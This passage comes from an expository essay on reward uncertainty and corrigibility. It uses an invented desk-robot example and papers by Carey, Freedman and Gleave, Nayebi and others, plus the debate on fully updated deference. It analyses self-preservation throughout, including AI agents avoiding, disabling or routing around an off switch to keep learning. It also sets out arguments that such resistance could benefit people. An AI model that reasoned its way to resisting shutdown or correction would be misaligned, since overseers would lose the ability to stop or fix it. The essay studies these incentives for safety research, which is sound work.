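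Even with a clear baseline, a penalty on side effects can protect the wrong thing. In the earlier example of spilled coffee, the penalty doesn't count the ruined papers as a side effect, because they would also be ruined if the AI did nothing.

The designer also has to choose the size of the penalty. Turner and colleagues interpret $\lambda$ loosely as the designer's belief about how wrong the main reward might be, so it is a crude, one-number version of reward uncertainty. In their tests, an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never ended an episode by reaching its goal. They suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This is fairly safe because a value that is too high leaves the robot idle, whereas an overconfident prior may lead it to shred a pile of papers.

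The best argument for penalties is that they can work even when the prior is wrong. An uncertain desk robot that believes 1 percent of piles are needed shreds without asking, whatever the real figure is, so it does no better than the plain fixed-objective robot. If its designer left out the "needed" column, even the worst-case rule doesn't help, because every remaining candidate reward favors shredding. The penalized robot gets 0 in both cases, because its penalty doesn't depend on how likely the owner is to need the papers. The penalty fails, though, if the robot's description of the desk leaves out the papers, because shredding them then counts as no change.

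## When the prior or the model of the human is wrong

When a reward-uncertain agent and a fixed-objective agent have comparable mistakes in them, whether the uncertain one still does better depends on the mistake. A designer can give the true reward zero probability or far too low a probability, leave out a feature the person cares about, or misdescribe how people act on what they want.

### Four mistakes on one desk

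In the invented desk example, the owner again needs one pile in ten, and snatches back 80 percent of the needed piles and 5 percent of the waste. Waiting for this reaction doesn't lower the payoff, but asking a question lowers it by 0.1.

If the designer sets the prior at 0.01, the robot plans to shred the papers without asking, just as the fixed-objective robot does. But if the owner snatches them back, Bayes' rule gives

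$$P(\text{needed} \mid \text{snatch}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.01}{0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.14.$$

The correct probability is 0.64, so the robot's estimate of 0.14 is still far too low. But the robot now asks, because it calculates an expected value of 0.76 for asking and only 0.17 for shredding. If it can't ask, it shreds the papers, because 0.14 is below the threshold of $1/6$. Shredding a snatched pile yields −2.84 on average.

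If the prior is zero, the top of the fraction stays zero after any snatch, shout or answer, so the robot has to treat every snatch as one of the owner's occasional mistakes.

A missing feature causes a different problem. Suppose the owner needs only signed papers, but the robot's description of a pile doesn't include signatures. All piles look alike to the robot, so it assumes they are either all needed or all waste. It asks about the first pile, probably hears that it is waste, and shreds every pile after that. One time in ten, it hears that the first pile is needed and never shreds anything.

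Finally, the robot might have the owner's habits backwards. It might think that people pick up waste to hand it over for shredding, and so expect the owner to take 80 percent of waste and 5 percent of needed papers. It would then shred the piles the owner snatches and hesitate over the rest.

The average true reward per pile in each case, over many piles, is:

| Robot | Can ask | Can't ask |
|---|---|---|
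| Fixed objective | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Uncertain, no mistakes | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Uncertain, prior of 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Uncertain, prior of zero | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Uncertain, missing feature | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Uncertain, owner's habits backwards | 0.41 | −0.36 |

A robot whose prior is ten times too low keeps almost all the advantage of being uncertain if it can ask its owner, but loses all of it if it can't. The last row is worse for Russell's side. A robot that misreads its owner can do much worse than one that ignores the owner, because it destroys the papers the owner is trying to save.

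### A reward with the wrong sign

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built a series of small games around a programming error. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. Only the human knows $\theta$, and the human tells the robot which action to take.

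The robot has the right formula in 90 percent of games. In the other 10 percent, its formula has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than the safe action's value of 1. The faulty robot is still uncertain about $\theta$ and learns about it from the human's orders, but nothing it could learn would make it choose the safe action.

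In 5 percent of games, the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, which leads to a loss of 50 and lowers the average by 2.5. Even if every other game earned the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6.

Giving the robot an off switch that it can choose to obey doesn't help. The faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on and zero from shutting down, so it carries on. The off-switch theorems don't protect the human here because they assume that the robot has the right probabilities over the true reward, and this robot gives the true formula zero probability.

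Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down when told to. The human can now order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. This earns 1 in the 90 percent of games with a working robot and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9.

Carey didn't include a fixed-objective agent, but the payoffs are simple enough to add one. The risky action is worth −24 on average, so a fixed-objective agent that uses this average always takes the safe action and earns 1. With the same sign error, the agent would think the average was 28, always take the risky action, and earn −24 on average.

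With a 10 percent chance that the sign is wrong and no off switch, the fixed-objective agent averages −1.5, and the uncertain agent averages −1.05 if the human's orders are always right. The uncertain agent's whole advantage comes from the games in which the sign is right, because both agents lose 24 on average when it is wrong.

The hard-coded switch helps both agents. Under the orders Carey describes, the fixed-objective agent would also earn 0.9. If the human instead allowed the risky action whenever it was harmless, the uncertain agent would earn an average of 1.45 and the fixed-objective agent would earn 1.

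### Features that nobody wrote down

Forgetting something that matters is a more common mistake than a sign error, and *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates it. In each round, a human who sometimes makes mistakes orders a robot to take one of ten actions. Ten features describe each action, and the robot uses the orders to estimate how much the human cares about each feature. It can then obey the order or do what it thinks the human would really want.

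If its model is correct, the best robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it does better whenever the human is less than perfectly rational. It has to disobey sometimes to get this advantage. But when Milli and colleagues removed features from the robot's model, it disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than the obedient robot. A robot whose model lacks the reason for an order is more likely to attribute the order to human error. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still eventually did better than the one that always obeys.

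The simulation compared the learner with an obedient robot, not with a fixed-objective agent missing the same features. A fixed-objective agent would have done poorly in this simulation. The researchers drew the human's preferences at random around zero, so every action had an average reward of zero, and an agent that pursued that average could only pick at random. Even a learner with missing features would probably beat it. A real designer would usually start with a better guess about the human's preferences.

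*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the same problem for a robot with a fixed objective. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the robot can't keep raising one attribute without eventually lowering another.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two in the objective. As the system optimizes that objective, true utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it started. The same thing happens if the objective contains any other pair of these attributes.

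Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that pursuing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually leaves the person arbitrarily badly off, provided that some attribute the objective omits can fall far enough, and that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The result holds regardless of how the robot optimizes or which attributes the designer chose.

The theorem also applies to some agents that are uncertain about their reward, so it is a weaker argument for reward uncertainty than it first appears. If all of an agent's candidate rewards leave out community well-being, their average does too, and the agent pursues that average once it has stopped learning. The researchers didn't test any Bayesian agents, whether or not their candidate rewards included community well-being.

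Two methods did help the person in their model. The robot could keep the unmentioned attributes constant, or the person could regularly give it a new objective based on the attributes that mattered most at that moment. The second method works only if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than the person can react. Together, the two methods lead to the best possible outcome. A person who rewrites the objective can also add an attribute that everyone had forgotten, which Bayes' rule can't do.

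### Wrong assumptions about people

An agent with a bad model of the human can infer the wrong reward even when the true one is among the candidates it considers. Part of that model is the set of options the person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because the flashy packaging caught their eye, and who never noticed a cheaper pack with more peanuts on the shelf. A robot that thinks the shopper considered both packs will conclude that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

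The desk robot can make this kind of mistake when its owner leaves the room. Suppose the robot can't ask, and knows that 30 percent of piles are needed, so it would normally leave them alone. It reaches for a pile and sees no reaction. Because it thinks the owner is watching, it lowers its estimate of the chance that the pile is needed to 8 percent. It then shreds the pile, for an average loss of 0.8. A robot that ignored the owner would have left the pile alone.

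Freedman and colleagues tested five ways a robot can be wrong about a person's options, using small grid worlds with lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route they could think of, and the robot interpreted it using the wrong list of options. The researchers measured how much less reward this robot earned than an identical robot with the right list.

The median loss was zero for all five types of mistake, because the robot usually chose an equally good route. The average loss was 0.23 or less for four of the types, one of which helped slightly. For the fifth, the average was 2.06 and the largest loss was 24.7. In that type, the robot wrongly thought the best route was available to the person, and didn't know about some of the routes that were. The person's choice could then be the worst of the routes the robot thought they had. If the person took the least bad of several routes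 through lava, the robot could conclude that they wanted a long walk through lava.

Again, no fixed-objective agent took part. An agent told only to reach the goal quickly might have walked through some lava, but it wouldn't have sought it out.

The other part of the human model is how people choose among their options. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various biases and found that a robot could often learn well from them if it knew which bias they had. Assuming that everyone was Boltzmann-rational hurt the robot's learning far more than the biases did. For example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead may walk toward a small reward because they can't see a larger one farther away. A robot with the Boltzmann model infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. The study compared robots with right and wrong models of the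 human, so it doesn't show how a robot with a fixed objective would have done.

### How accurate does the human model have to be?

Two groups of researchers have reached quite different conclusions about whether a nearly correct human model gives a nearly correct reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are mostly optimistic. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the ones the robot infers. Let $D$ be the average gap between the person's real behavior and the robot's model of it, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Under their main assumption,

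$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D.$$

The constant $c$ is larger when behavior depends more sharply on the reward. Halving the error in the human model halves the upper bound on the squared error in the reward.

The assumption is roughly that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further doesn't make the action attractive again. This plausible assumption fails in a simple navigation problem in the paper. The researchers proved that without this assumption, a person can behave almost exactly as the model predicts and the robot can still infer a wildly wrong reward. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the person would have to deviate from the model at precisely the actions the robot happened to observe.

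Their experiments support the optimistic view. They simulated people who were shortsighted, who overestimated their control over events, or who were still learning the task. They also recorded ten people playing a moon-landing game. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As the robot's model came closer to the players' real behavior, the error in the inferred reward kept shrinking.

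In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. If every number in a reward function is tiny, reversing all the signs barely changes the numbers but reverses every preference. Skalse and Abate instead count two reward functions as close if they rank policies similarly.

By this measure, the usual models of human behavior offer no guarantee if the robot is even slightly wrong about how much people discount the future. Some changes to a reward have no effect on behavior because a gain at one moment cancels a loss at another. The cancellation is exact at only one discount rate. Any other rate leaves a remainder, which can outweigh the rest of the reward because the original change can be arbitrarily large. The inferred reward can then be almost unrelated to the true one. Skalse and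 Abate prove the same thing for small errors about how actions lead to results. However, the robot can be completely wrong about $\beta$, the number that measures how reliably people pick better options, without harming the ranking it infers.

The two sets of results are compatible. The first describes what tends to happen when behavior is smooth and one reward clearly fits the data best, while the second describes the worst case over every reward that could have produced the behavior. Neither study compared an agent acting on its inferred reward with a fixed-objective agent, so both leave open whether a bad inference is worse than a designer's bad guess.

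### When a small mistake is cheap

So many errors do little harm, as the defense claims, but the size of a mistake doesn't determine how much harm it does. Carey's programmer got only one character wrong, while the desk robot lost just 0.01 per pile with a prior that was wrong by a factor of ten.

The uncertain agent's advantage depends more on whether evidence can still correct it. If its prior gives the true reward some probability and the person's behavior points toward that reward, the agent can recover, as long as the evidence arrives before it does something irreversible. A fixed-objective agent can't recover this way, so the uncertain agent has an advantage. If the prior excludes the true reward, the two agents are about equally bad. If the agent treats evidence for a reward as evidence against it, uncertainty can be worse than a fixed objective, because more observation takes the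 agent further from what the person wants.

None of the studies described here included a fixed-objective agent with a comparable mistake, so nobody has measured how often each of these cases occurs. The worst cases seem to be rare, since the median losses in the grid worlds were zero. But a few rare cases can account for almost all of the average loss, as they did for Freedman and colleagues' fifth type of mistake.

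*Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, a review of Russell's book, objects more broadly that the approach needs several components to be "right enough". The agent must model human mistakes and beliefs, and identify which thing in the world is the person whose preferences it should learn. The review argues instead for an agent that takes whichever action it predicts a person would rate highest after careful thought, and claims that errors would make such an agent less useful rather than dangerous. One commenter replied that somebody would still have to specify what careful thought means.

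### Broader priors

The obvious remedy for a missing reward is to give the agent more candidate rewards. According to the same review, Russell would address this kind of problem by making sure the true reward is among the candidates and letting the agent add features it didn't know about before. Milli and colleagues' simulation supports this, since extra features did little harm and missing ones did a lot. Freedman and colleagues similarly suggest that a robot should err on the side of assuming people had many options.

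The desk robot's designer could add a column for "the papers matter for some reason I haven't thought of". If that column had a probability of 1 percent, it would make the robot ask only if the loss in it were more than 10. So the designer still has to choose a probability and a loss for something they haven't thought of, and if those numbers are too low, the column won't change what the robot does.

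A broad prior also makes inference harder. Skalse and Abate's worst cases depend on strange rewards that fit the behavior as well as the true reward does. They point out that a shorter list of candidate rewards might rule these out, but only helps if the true reward is still on it. A designer who lengthens the list to avoid leaving out the true reward therefore adds more rewards that the robot could mistake for it.

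Carey doubts that a broad enough prior is possible. For the off-switch results to hold in practice, the agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, but exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Designers would have to use shortcuts, which could also contain errors.

### Noticing a bad fit

An agent can also check whether its model predicts what people do. A desk robot with a prior of zero expects the owner to snatch back 5 percent of piles, but the owner snatches back 12.5 percent. After 100 piles, the robot will probably have seen about 12 snatches. If its model were right, the chance of seeing at least that many would be less than one in 200. The robot can't update toward the truth, but it could have a rule to stop and call its designer when its predictions are this far off. By then it will have shredded about ten piles that the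 owner needed.

The robot that had the owner's habits backwards would discover its mistake much sooner, because it expects snatches on almost three piles in four. But the check can't catch every mistake. The two robots described earlier would both pass, because their opposite beliefs led to the same predictions.

Milli and colleagues tried a check of this kind. Their robot obeyed the first ten orders unconditionally while calculating how often it would have obeyed if each order had been the only one it had seen. A robot that picks the reward under which the order is most likely should nearly always obey a single order, so if it would often have disobeyed, that suggests its model lacks some features. In that case, the robot obeyed all later orders too. It did better than a robot without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

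Carey describes a failure that the check would miss. Suppose a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one, and always performs the bad one when it selects either. It watches the human choose the good action repeatedly and counts every prediction as correct. After the trial period, it performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will have learned to ignore the off switch.

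### A separate override

The hard-coded switch in Carey's games works because it doesn't depend on the prior, the reward or the model of the human. Carey argues that an off switch should be a last resort, and so should depend on as little as possible. The ideal would be a small module, simple enough for people to verify, that detects shutdown commands and overrides the rest of the system.

The rest of the system also has to leave the module alone. In one of Carey's later games, the robot can take a route on which the switch doesn't work. A faulty robot that expects 54 from carrying on takes this route, and the expected loss returns. A large reward for shutting down doesn't fix this, because working and faulty robots would both shut down without doing anything useful. A simple version of utility indifference works if avoiding the switch lowers the robot's utility even slightly, but the robot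 will avoid the switch if doing so raises its utility by a trivial amount, for example because it can use the switch's parts for something else.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proposes building the protection into the agent's objective instead. The agent has five separate scores, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, limiting its impact, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a failure to wait for approval.

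The scores don't have to be perfect. If $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in the agent's learned total score and $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is how far its planning falls short of the best, then in a single step

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \;\le\; C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}).$$

The agent fails here if it acts or shuts down without waiting for the human, lies, or changes too much. The constant $C$ is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger. This result proves a version of the claim that small errors do little harm, and it covers Carey's case. A sign error in the task reward counts as small if the designer gives the task a small enough weight, but a sign error in the score for waiting would be large and would make the guarantee useless.

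Nayebi extends the proof to many steps, but only for agents that care very little about the future. The proof requires every safety margin to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by the largest possible task reward. The smallest margin is at most the weight on limiting impact, and $B_{\max}$ is more than four times that weight. The requirement can therefore be met only if $\gamma$ is below $1/9$, which means the agent values a reward two steps away at less than 1.3 percent of an immediate one.

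Nayebi also proves that an agent can accept every correction and still leave people worse off. Guaranteeing a benefit also requires Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution. A desk robot with a prior of 0.01 or zero still earns 0.9 per pile if it always waits for approval from an owner who never makes mistakes.

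## Whether deference lasts once the agent has learned

In the off-switch game, an uncertain agent defers because the human knows something about the true reward that the agent doesn't. This reason weakens if the agent learns well. Eventually the agent becomes *fully updated*, meaning it expects that no further evidence about what people want would be worth the effort of gathering it. It then pursues the average of its remaining candidate rewards as if that average were a fixed objective.

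Researchers at MIRI argue that this undermines deference long before the learning is over. Their argument, in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, has five steps:

1. An uncertain AI lets people shut it down because they know something about its ideal goal that it doesn't.
2. What people know affects what they do, so the AI can learn it by watching them.
3. The AI can learn more, and make use of it, if it stays on.
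4. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer, and it pursues its best estimate of the goal directly.
5. An AI that foresees this has a reason to avoid being shut down now.

### Three possible goals

In Arbital's example, an AI gives equal probability to three utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$, which score outcomes much as reward functions do. No single outcome is close to the best for all three. The AI also believes that people know which function is correct, meaning that whatever they pursue will score fairly well under that function.

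The AI begins by acting mostly on $U_1$, and then sees its programmers approach the shutdown button. It concludes that $U_1$ is wrong, which leaves $U_2$ and $U_3$ at 50 percent each. Let $u$ be the best compromise it can find between them, and let $v_2$ and $v_3$ be the outcomes people would reach without the AI if $U_2$ or $U_3$ were correct. The AI prefers shutting down to the compromise when

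$$0.5\,U_2(u) + 0.5\,U_3(u) < 0.5\,U_2(v_2) + 0.5\,U_3(v_3).$$

This can hold even if people are much less capable than the AI. Suppose the AI can score 10 by pursuing the correct function and 0 by pursuing a wrong one, the compromise scores 5 either way, and people on their own would score 6. With these invented numbers, the AI's options are worth:

| Option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Continue with $U_1$ | 0 |
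| Switch to $U_2$ | 5 |
| Switch to $U_3$ | 5 |
| Pursue the compromise | 5 |
| Shut down and leave it to people | 6 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which function is correct, then pursue it | almost 10 |

If the AI had only the first five options, it would shut down, but with the sixth it would stay on. People were worth deferring to because they knew which function was correct, and an AI that stays on can learn that from them.

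Even without the sixth option, the AI defers only if its candidate objectives differ enough to make a compromise between them unattractive. Arbital gives the example of an AI that is sure people want either paperclips or staples. Filling half the universe with each would probably score better, on average, than anything people would plausibly do. A wider range of candidates makes compromise worse and shutdown more attractive, but it also makes learning which one is right more valuable.

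Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this gap in their original paper. In their game, the robot learns only from the human's decision about the switch. They wrote that a robot with other sources of information might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it could, and then decide whether to act.

### Preventing the AI from learning

The AI defers only if it thinks people would do different things depending on which function is correct, and in that case it can learn the answer by watching them. So making it believe that it can't find out which function is correct would not keep it deferring.

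People might act the same way whichever of the remaining candidate functions was correct, because that action works well for all of them. The AI would then learn nothing from watching people, but Arbital points out that a more capable AI could probably find an action that works even better for all the candidates. If human behavior has no connection to the correct function, the AI has no reason to defer to people.

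Arbital also suggests that, in a real solution, the AI would have to take an attempted shutdown as evidence that its own reasoning will lead it to the wrong goal, however much it learns. This is difficult because an AI normally takes such evidence into account and then trusts its updated conclusion. Arbital suggests that a solution might need a new kind of belief about one's own flaws, but leaves the problem open.

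### Resisting before the learning is done

Let $T$ be the utility function the AI would have after learning everything it reasonably could, with any remaining uncertainty averaged out. Arbital argues that for any prior anyone currently knows how to write, $T$ is likely to be far from what people really want. The AI would also have a reason to resist changes to its prior, because a new prior might lead it to something other than $T$. A sufficiently intelligent AI would therefore be no easier to shut down than one that had $T$ as its objective from the start.

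The AI can reason this way without knowing what $T$ is, as long as it can estimate how much it would gain by learning first. Whether it gains enough depends on the situation. In the invented desk example, suppose 100 piles are due, one in ten is needed, and the owner orders the robot, which can't ask questions, to switch off for good. Working alone, the owner would keep every needed pile and have time to shred 60 of the 90 piles of waste, for a total reward of 60. If the robot shredded everything, the total would be 40, so a robot that can't learn anything more switches off.

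Now suppose the robot can ignore the order, watch the owner sort ten piles, and learn to tell needed papers from waste. On average, the first ten piles would bring a total of 6 and the other 90 a total of 81, or 87 altogether. That is 27 more than the robot expects from obeying, or 0.3 more for each pile after the tenth. If getting around the switch lowered the total by 3, ignoring the order would be worthwhile only if there were more than 20 piles to sort. So the longer the job ahead, the more reason the robot has to resist.

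### Playing the off-switch game repeatedly

In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) found the same incentive when they extended the off-switch game to 100 rounds. The robot has two possible actions. It proposes one in the first round, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that the proposed action is bad, but it has 99 rounds left in which the other action might turn out to be good. Its best move is to skip the rest of the round, stay on and propose the other action.

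If the other action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −2 per round, there is an even chance that the human will approve an action worth 198 over the remaining rounds. Staying on is therefore worth 99 on average, compared with 0 for shutting down.

Freedman and Gleave fixed this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without shutting the robot down. If a rational human chooses shutdown over "wait", the robot learns that nothing it might propose later is worth staying on for, so it has no reason to resist.

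The fix shows that the sixth option in Arbital's example also depends on what the AI believes about people. If the desk robot's owner were perfectly rational and knew that the robot could learn the job by watching ten piles, the owner would let it watch. An order to switch off for good would then be evidence that the robot was not going to learn the job. The robot has a reason to ignore the order only if it thinks the owner may have misjudged whether it would learn. Arbital's AI can think this because it believes that people are only fairly good at pursuing its candidate functions.

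Such mistakes are hard to rule out. Freedman and Gleave expect people to make more of them as plans get longer, which makes the robot more willing to ignore shutdown commands. Having the robot ask about each small step could reduce the errors, but a robot that asks before picking up every mug is practically useless.

More encouragingly, they also found that the robots that failed to shut down typically paused to get more information or did something relatively cautious. These robots were unlikely to carry out the plan that had made the human want to stop them. A robot that is uncertain about its objective can therefore refuse to shut down and still treat the command as evidence about that objective, which a fixed-objective robot can't do.

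### Russell's replies

The writer Scott Alexander explained MIRI's argument in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), then published replies by Russell and by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky. Alexander's example is an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color and is uncertain only about which color that is. When people try to shut it down, they point out that it can't be sure of the color. It asks them, learns that the answer is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

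Russell objects that an AI could become certain of such a terrible objective only if its designer gave it a prior that excluded everything except paperclips. He proposes starting with a weak prior and letting the AI gradually learn what people want. While it still has something to learn, it will act cautiously, ask permission and observe. He thinks the example shows only what was already known, that an AI with a fixed, known objective has no incentive to let people switch it off.

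Russell's second reply is about the AI's plan to stay on and keep observing. He sees no problem with this if observing is certain to be harmless. If it might do harm, for example because the AI is using scarce resources or blocking train tracks, the off-switch argument applies to observing too. The AI should then announce its plan and let people decide.

This reply works if people judge the plan correctly, as in the version of the game with a "wait" answer. The reply is less convincing if the AI thinks people might stop it by mistake, because the off-switch theorems don't rule out its bypassing them in that case. Even if observing is harmless, the AI may later use what it learns to do something harmful.

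Russell also considers a prior that excludes the true utility function but includes one that is 0.1 percent off, by which he means that people would still get at least 99.9 percent of the utility they could have had. They would probably be far better off than if they had pursued their goals without help. That is hard to dispute, but it assumes that the error has only a small effect. Carey's games have already shown that a one-character error in a formula can be disastrous.

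Thorstad makes a more recent argument for Russell's side. A shutdown request is a credible sign that something very bad may happen if the AI continues, especially if people can say how worried they are. An AI that takes this into account may prefer to shut down. Critics therefore have to show that even after an emphatic warning, AIs will be badly confused about what people want or largely indifferent to it, not just that AIs will sometimes fail to do what people want.

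An AI that is nearly certain an action is good can still respond when people ask it to stop. Suppose it thinks the action has a one in a thousand chance of causing a loss of 500, and otherwise gains 1. The action is worth about 0.5 on average, so the AI goes ahead. If people then ask it to stop, and they are 20 times as likely to ask when the action would cause the loss as when it wouldn't, the chance of the loss rises to about 2 percent. The action is now worth about −8.8 on average, so the AI stops.

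But if the AI's initial estimate had been below about one in 10,000, the same request wouldn't have stopped it. A comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes an AI that is convinced you love vanilla ice cream. When you ask for chocolate, it may decide that you are biased against admitting what you really like.

### Yudkowsky's answers

Yudkowsky replies that an AI can stop learning while it is still uncertain. It stops when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining uncertainty, or when such evidence is no longer worth getting. It can foresee this and act to protect itself beforehand.

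The desk robot, for example, stops asking once the chance that a pile is needed falls below 2 percent. It would then be wrong about up to one pile in fifty and have no reason to find out which ones.

*Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* points to a theorem showing that the information an AI expects to gain about its goal falls to zero fairly fast. This happens because the AI has a limited amount to learn. If it starts with a thousand equally likely candidate rewards, for example, truthful answers to ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to identify the right one. The AI keeps learning for longer if people's preferences keep changing or new situations raise new questions.

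Yudkowsky also thinks that any learning rule anyone now knows how to state would leave the AI with an average so far from human values that maximizing it would destroy everything people care about. This claim is much stronger than saying that the AI will make some mistakes, and Yudkowsky doesn't prove it in the exchange. In the simulations of misspecified learners described earlier, most losses were small and a few were very large, but those learners were far too simple to be good evidence about an AI that could take over the world.

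In his last answer, Yudkowsky distinguishes a corrigible AI from a *sovereign* one, which people can safely leave to act on its own judgment because it wants the right things. He allows that a perfect learning rule would produce a well-aligned sovereign, but says it wouldn't produce a corrigible AI. If the designers had left out a line of code, the AI wouldn't let them add it.

A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* similarly objected that an assistance game lets people correct the AI's beliefs about its objective, but not the rules it uses to form those beliefs. Ideally, people could correct both.

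Alexander declined to pick a winner, but said the main disagreement was whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that nobody can correct. Russell's replies succeed if this can't happen, and Yudkowsky's succeed if it can. Yudkowsky agrees with Russell that having an AI learn human values improves on writing them down by hand, but denies that it makes the AI any easier to shut down.

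### When resisting shutdown would be good for people

Rohin Shah accepts that an uncertain AI would probably disable its off switch, learn all it could and then optimize for what it had learned. But if the AI gives the true reward enough probability among its candidate rewards, and learns competently, it resists only because it knows better than people do what they want, and they end up better off than if it had obeyed. A commenter on *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* calls such an AI "aligned but not corrigible" and doesn't find the problem of fully updated deference very compelling.

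Knowing what people want doesn't by itself make an AI resist shutdown. Carey and Everitt prove that an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should, under conditions that include knowing the person's values. If the agent is right about those values and the person is right to ask for shutdown, they agree that it should shut down.

Shah still thinks people need an AI they can shut down, because its designers may have left out the true reward. Uncertainty about the reward isn't enough to ensure they can. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result applies only to an AI already trying to optimize a human's utility, and that building one is a difficult open problem.

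In the desk example, the result of ignoring the owner depends on whether the robot is right. The robot that ignored its owner and learned the job raised the total from 60 to 87. If the designer instead gives the robot a prior probability of zero that any papers are needed, it expects to earn 100 by shredding everything. It therefore also ignores the order, exactly as the fixed-objective robot does, and the true total is 40.

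When the robot refuses to switch off, the owner may not be able to tell whether the refusal will gain them 27 or lose them 20. If those were the only possibilities, a robot that ignored such orders would be better for the owner on average only if its chance of being right were above 43 percent. If a wrong refusal would lose them 1,000, that chance would have to be above 97 percent. So the case for letting a well-informed AI overrule people gets weaker as the possible damage grows, even if the AI is usually right.

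Vendrov (2022) divides the problem of fully updated deference into a bad prior and the burden of keeping beliefs accurate. The desk example suggests that the bad prior is more serious. A robot that stops asking at 2 percent still makes mistakes, but if it correctly estimates the loss from a mistake and the burden of an interruption, preventing those mistakes would be worse for the owner than the mistakes themselves. A robot with a prior of zero can't recover even if its questions are no burden at all. The burden of learning becomes dangerous when the robot underestimates the loss from a mistake, because it then stops asking too early.

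### A temporary safeguard

Paul Christiano, who doubts that anyone can infer human goals well in general, thinks this approach may still serve as a stopgap. An AI that will eventually stop deferring can be useful if people find and fix its mistakes before then. They need its deference most at the beginning, when they have had the least time to discover what is wrong with it. A fixed-objective AI has no such period of deference unless its designer adds one, for example by making it obey stop commands.

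MIRI replies that a capable AI will see the end of this period coming and resist early. Arbital suggests that even reasoning below the human level might be enough for this. But an AI also needs a realistic way to resist, and enough future work to make resisting worthwhile. In the desk example, the robot had no reason to get around the switch if doing so meant a loss of 3 and 20 or fewer piles were due. Developers could therefore make the stopgap last longer by giving an AI short assignments and securing its off switch separately, although these measures would also help with a fixed-objective AI.

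The uncertain AI keeps its advantage over a fixed-objective one if its prior includes the true reward and it interprets people well enough to learn that reward. It may eventually refuse to shut down, but by then it is pursuing what people want, while the fixed-objective AI is still pursuing whatever its designer wrote. If the uncertain AI is learning the wrong reward but can't yet foresee or prevent correction, its advantage is temporary, and the value of that advantage depends on whether people use the time to correct the AI.

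If the agent is converging on a wrong reward $T$ and can already protect itself, it is no easier to stop than a fixed-objective AI. It might still do less damage, because evidence about people may have brought $T$ closer to the true reward than a designer's guess would have been. But the evidence could also have left $T$ further away than that guess, as with the desk robot that had its owner's habits backwards.

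## Whether the specification problem is solved or only renamed

A designer who can't write down what people want can write a prior and a human model instead, and leave the agent to work out the rest. Critics reply that this only gives the specification problem a new name. They may mean any of these charges:

- An uncertain agent still maximizes one fixed criterion, so it is a fixed-objective agent in disguise.
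- A correct prior and human model are as hard to write as a correct reward.
- Nobody knows how to train a system to have this objective, even if somebody could write it down.

### The criterion is still fixed

The charge about the fixed criterion is true, and the proof is short. Let $h$ be a complete history of what the agent saw and did, including everything the person said, and let $R_\theta(h)$ be the total reward of that history if $\theta$ is what the person wants. A policy's expected reward across all the candidates is then

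$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_\theta(h)\mid\theta] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[F(h)], \qquad F(h) = \sum_\theta P(\theta\mid h)\,R_\theta(h).$$

The designer fixes $F$ by choosing the candidates, the prior and the human model. A fixed-objective agent given $F$ as its reward would do everything the uncertain agent does, including asking questions and acting on the answers. This result holds even while the agent is still learning, whereas the earlier proof about average rewards covered only agents that can learn nothing more.

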